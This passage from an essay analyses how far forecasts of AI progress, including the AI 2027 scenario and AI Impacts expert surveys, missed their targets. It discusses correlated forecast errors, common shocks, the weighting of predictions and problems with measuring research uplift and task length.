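The value c = 0.5 is only an illustration. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate with scores on the other benchmarks in the 2025 survey, perhaps because one underlying capability affects them all. But this correlation is across AI models and doesn't show that forecast errors correlate across benchmarks.

Newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores on different benchmarks would correlate strongly even if each rose as forecasters expected, apart from its own noise. In that case c would be zero. The errors share a cause only if forecasters misjudge how fast the underlying capability will grow.

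One year of results can't settle the question. The survey's four benchmark forecasts averaged 6.55 points too low, and their errors varied around that average with a standard deviation of 12. With that much noise and no shock at all, the average of four errors would typically be about 6 points from zero, so the results fit c = 0 well. But if c were 0.5, the average error would be this small in about 37% of years, and if it were 0.8, in about 21%. (These figures treat the standard deviation as exact and the errors as normally distributed.)

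A single year also can't distinguish a shock from a habit of forecasting too low, so we need several years with the same kind of question. Even if we could measure each year's shock perfectly, the 95% range for the shock's variance after two years would run from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times the estimate. Ten years would narrow the range to between half and 3.3 times the estimate.

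The AI Impacts surveys offer better evidence, because experts answered the same questions in different years. The 2016 group's errors were evenly split between too early and too late, but nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 group expected and none came later. If early and late were equally likely and the milestones were independent, all nine would fall on the same side about 0.4% of the time. ChatGPT accounts for five of the nine, which is the kind of common cause in the model. But there are only two groups, and the 2022 group might have been too cautious for reasons unrelated to any shock.

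The AI Futures Project also moved its own expected dates later during 2025, after slower progress than in the scenario, and then earlier in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027. This looks like a slow year followed by a fast one, although changes in forecasters' opinions are only indirect evidence of the shocks.

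Most other forecasters also expected too little progress. According to Todd, the main exception was AI company leaders, who were mostly a little too optimistic. Agreement among so many groups is weaker evidence than it seems because they were forecasting the same events, so unexpectedly fast progress would have made all their forecasts too low.

A common shock can also determine which forecasters look best. In a year when AI progresses quickly, those with the highest forecasts score best, whether or not they understand AI better. In the 2025 survey, where the average benchmark error was small, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

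A single shock can't explain every error, though. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted a review of Ajeya Cotra's older AI forecast. According to the review, she was roughly right about spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when they improved by 200%. Some smaller errors happened to go in the same direction. The model would need at least two shocks here, one for computing power and another for algorithms.

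### Objections to a single pace

The choice of weights changes the result by about 20 percentage points, from a median of 84% across individual predictions to the 65% headline. Lifland and Kokotajlo defend their choice by arguing that computing power is less central to AI progress than AI's abilities are, and that most of their uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. Correlation is another reason to give the seven computing predictions less weight. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, their effective number would be 1.75, so nearly half the weight would be too much. The effective number doesn't show how much weight each category should have, though.

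Pace is also a poor measure for some quantities, because their starting values are estimates that may be revised. Suppose AI 2027 estimated in April 2025 that AI made research 1.2 times as fast, and predicted 1.4 by December. Its authors later decide that the true figures were 1.0 in April and 1.2 in December. Progress was zero if measured from the original starting value, but on pace if measured from the revised one.

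Something like this happened with uplift. The authors lowered their estimate for early 2025, partly because a METR trial had found that AI tools slowed programmers down. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project said this had arguably made the grade too harsh, and in August it accepted that "pace" was a less natural measure for uplift than for the other quantities. The grade does reflect an error, but in their original estimate for early 2025 and not in their forecast of growth.

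The authors gave a less convincing reply about public concern. The survey showed no change, but AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. They may be right, but replacing a measure because the forecast missed it would make the grade meaningless.

The 65% and 75% figures don't reflect two errors in predictions that can't be expressed as a pace. The scenario predicted that China would bring its AI projects together under the state in mid-2026, which the AI Futures Project counted as a miss. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors judged the real lead in late 2025 to be no more than two months.

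In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to the quantities themselves. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work. According to his analysis of OpenAI's internal data, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the scenario or METR's trend would predict. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they wrote.

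Five months is a short record, and Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied. The two findings may also be compatible, because AI could speed up a company's research by doing thousands of short tasks while still failing at long ones. Progress would then be ahead of the scenario's schedule on research speed and behind it on task length, so an average of the two would not describe either.
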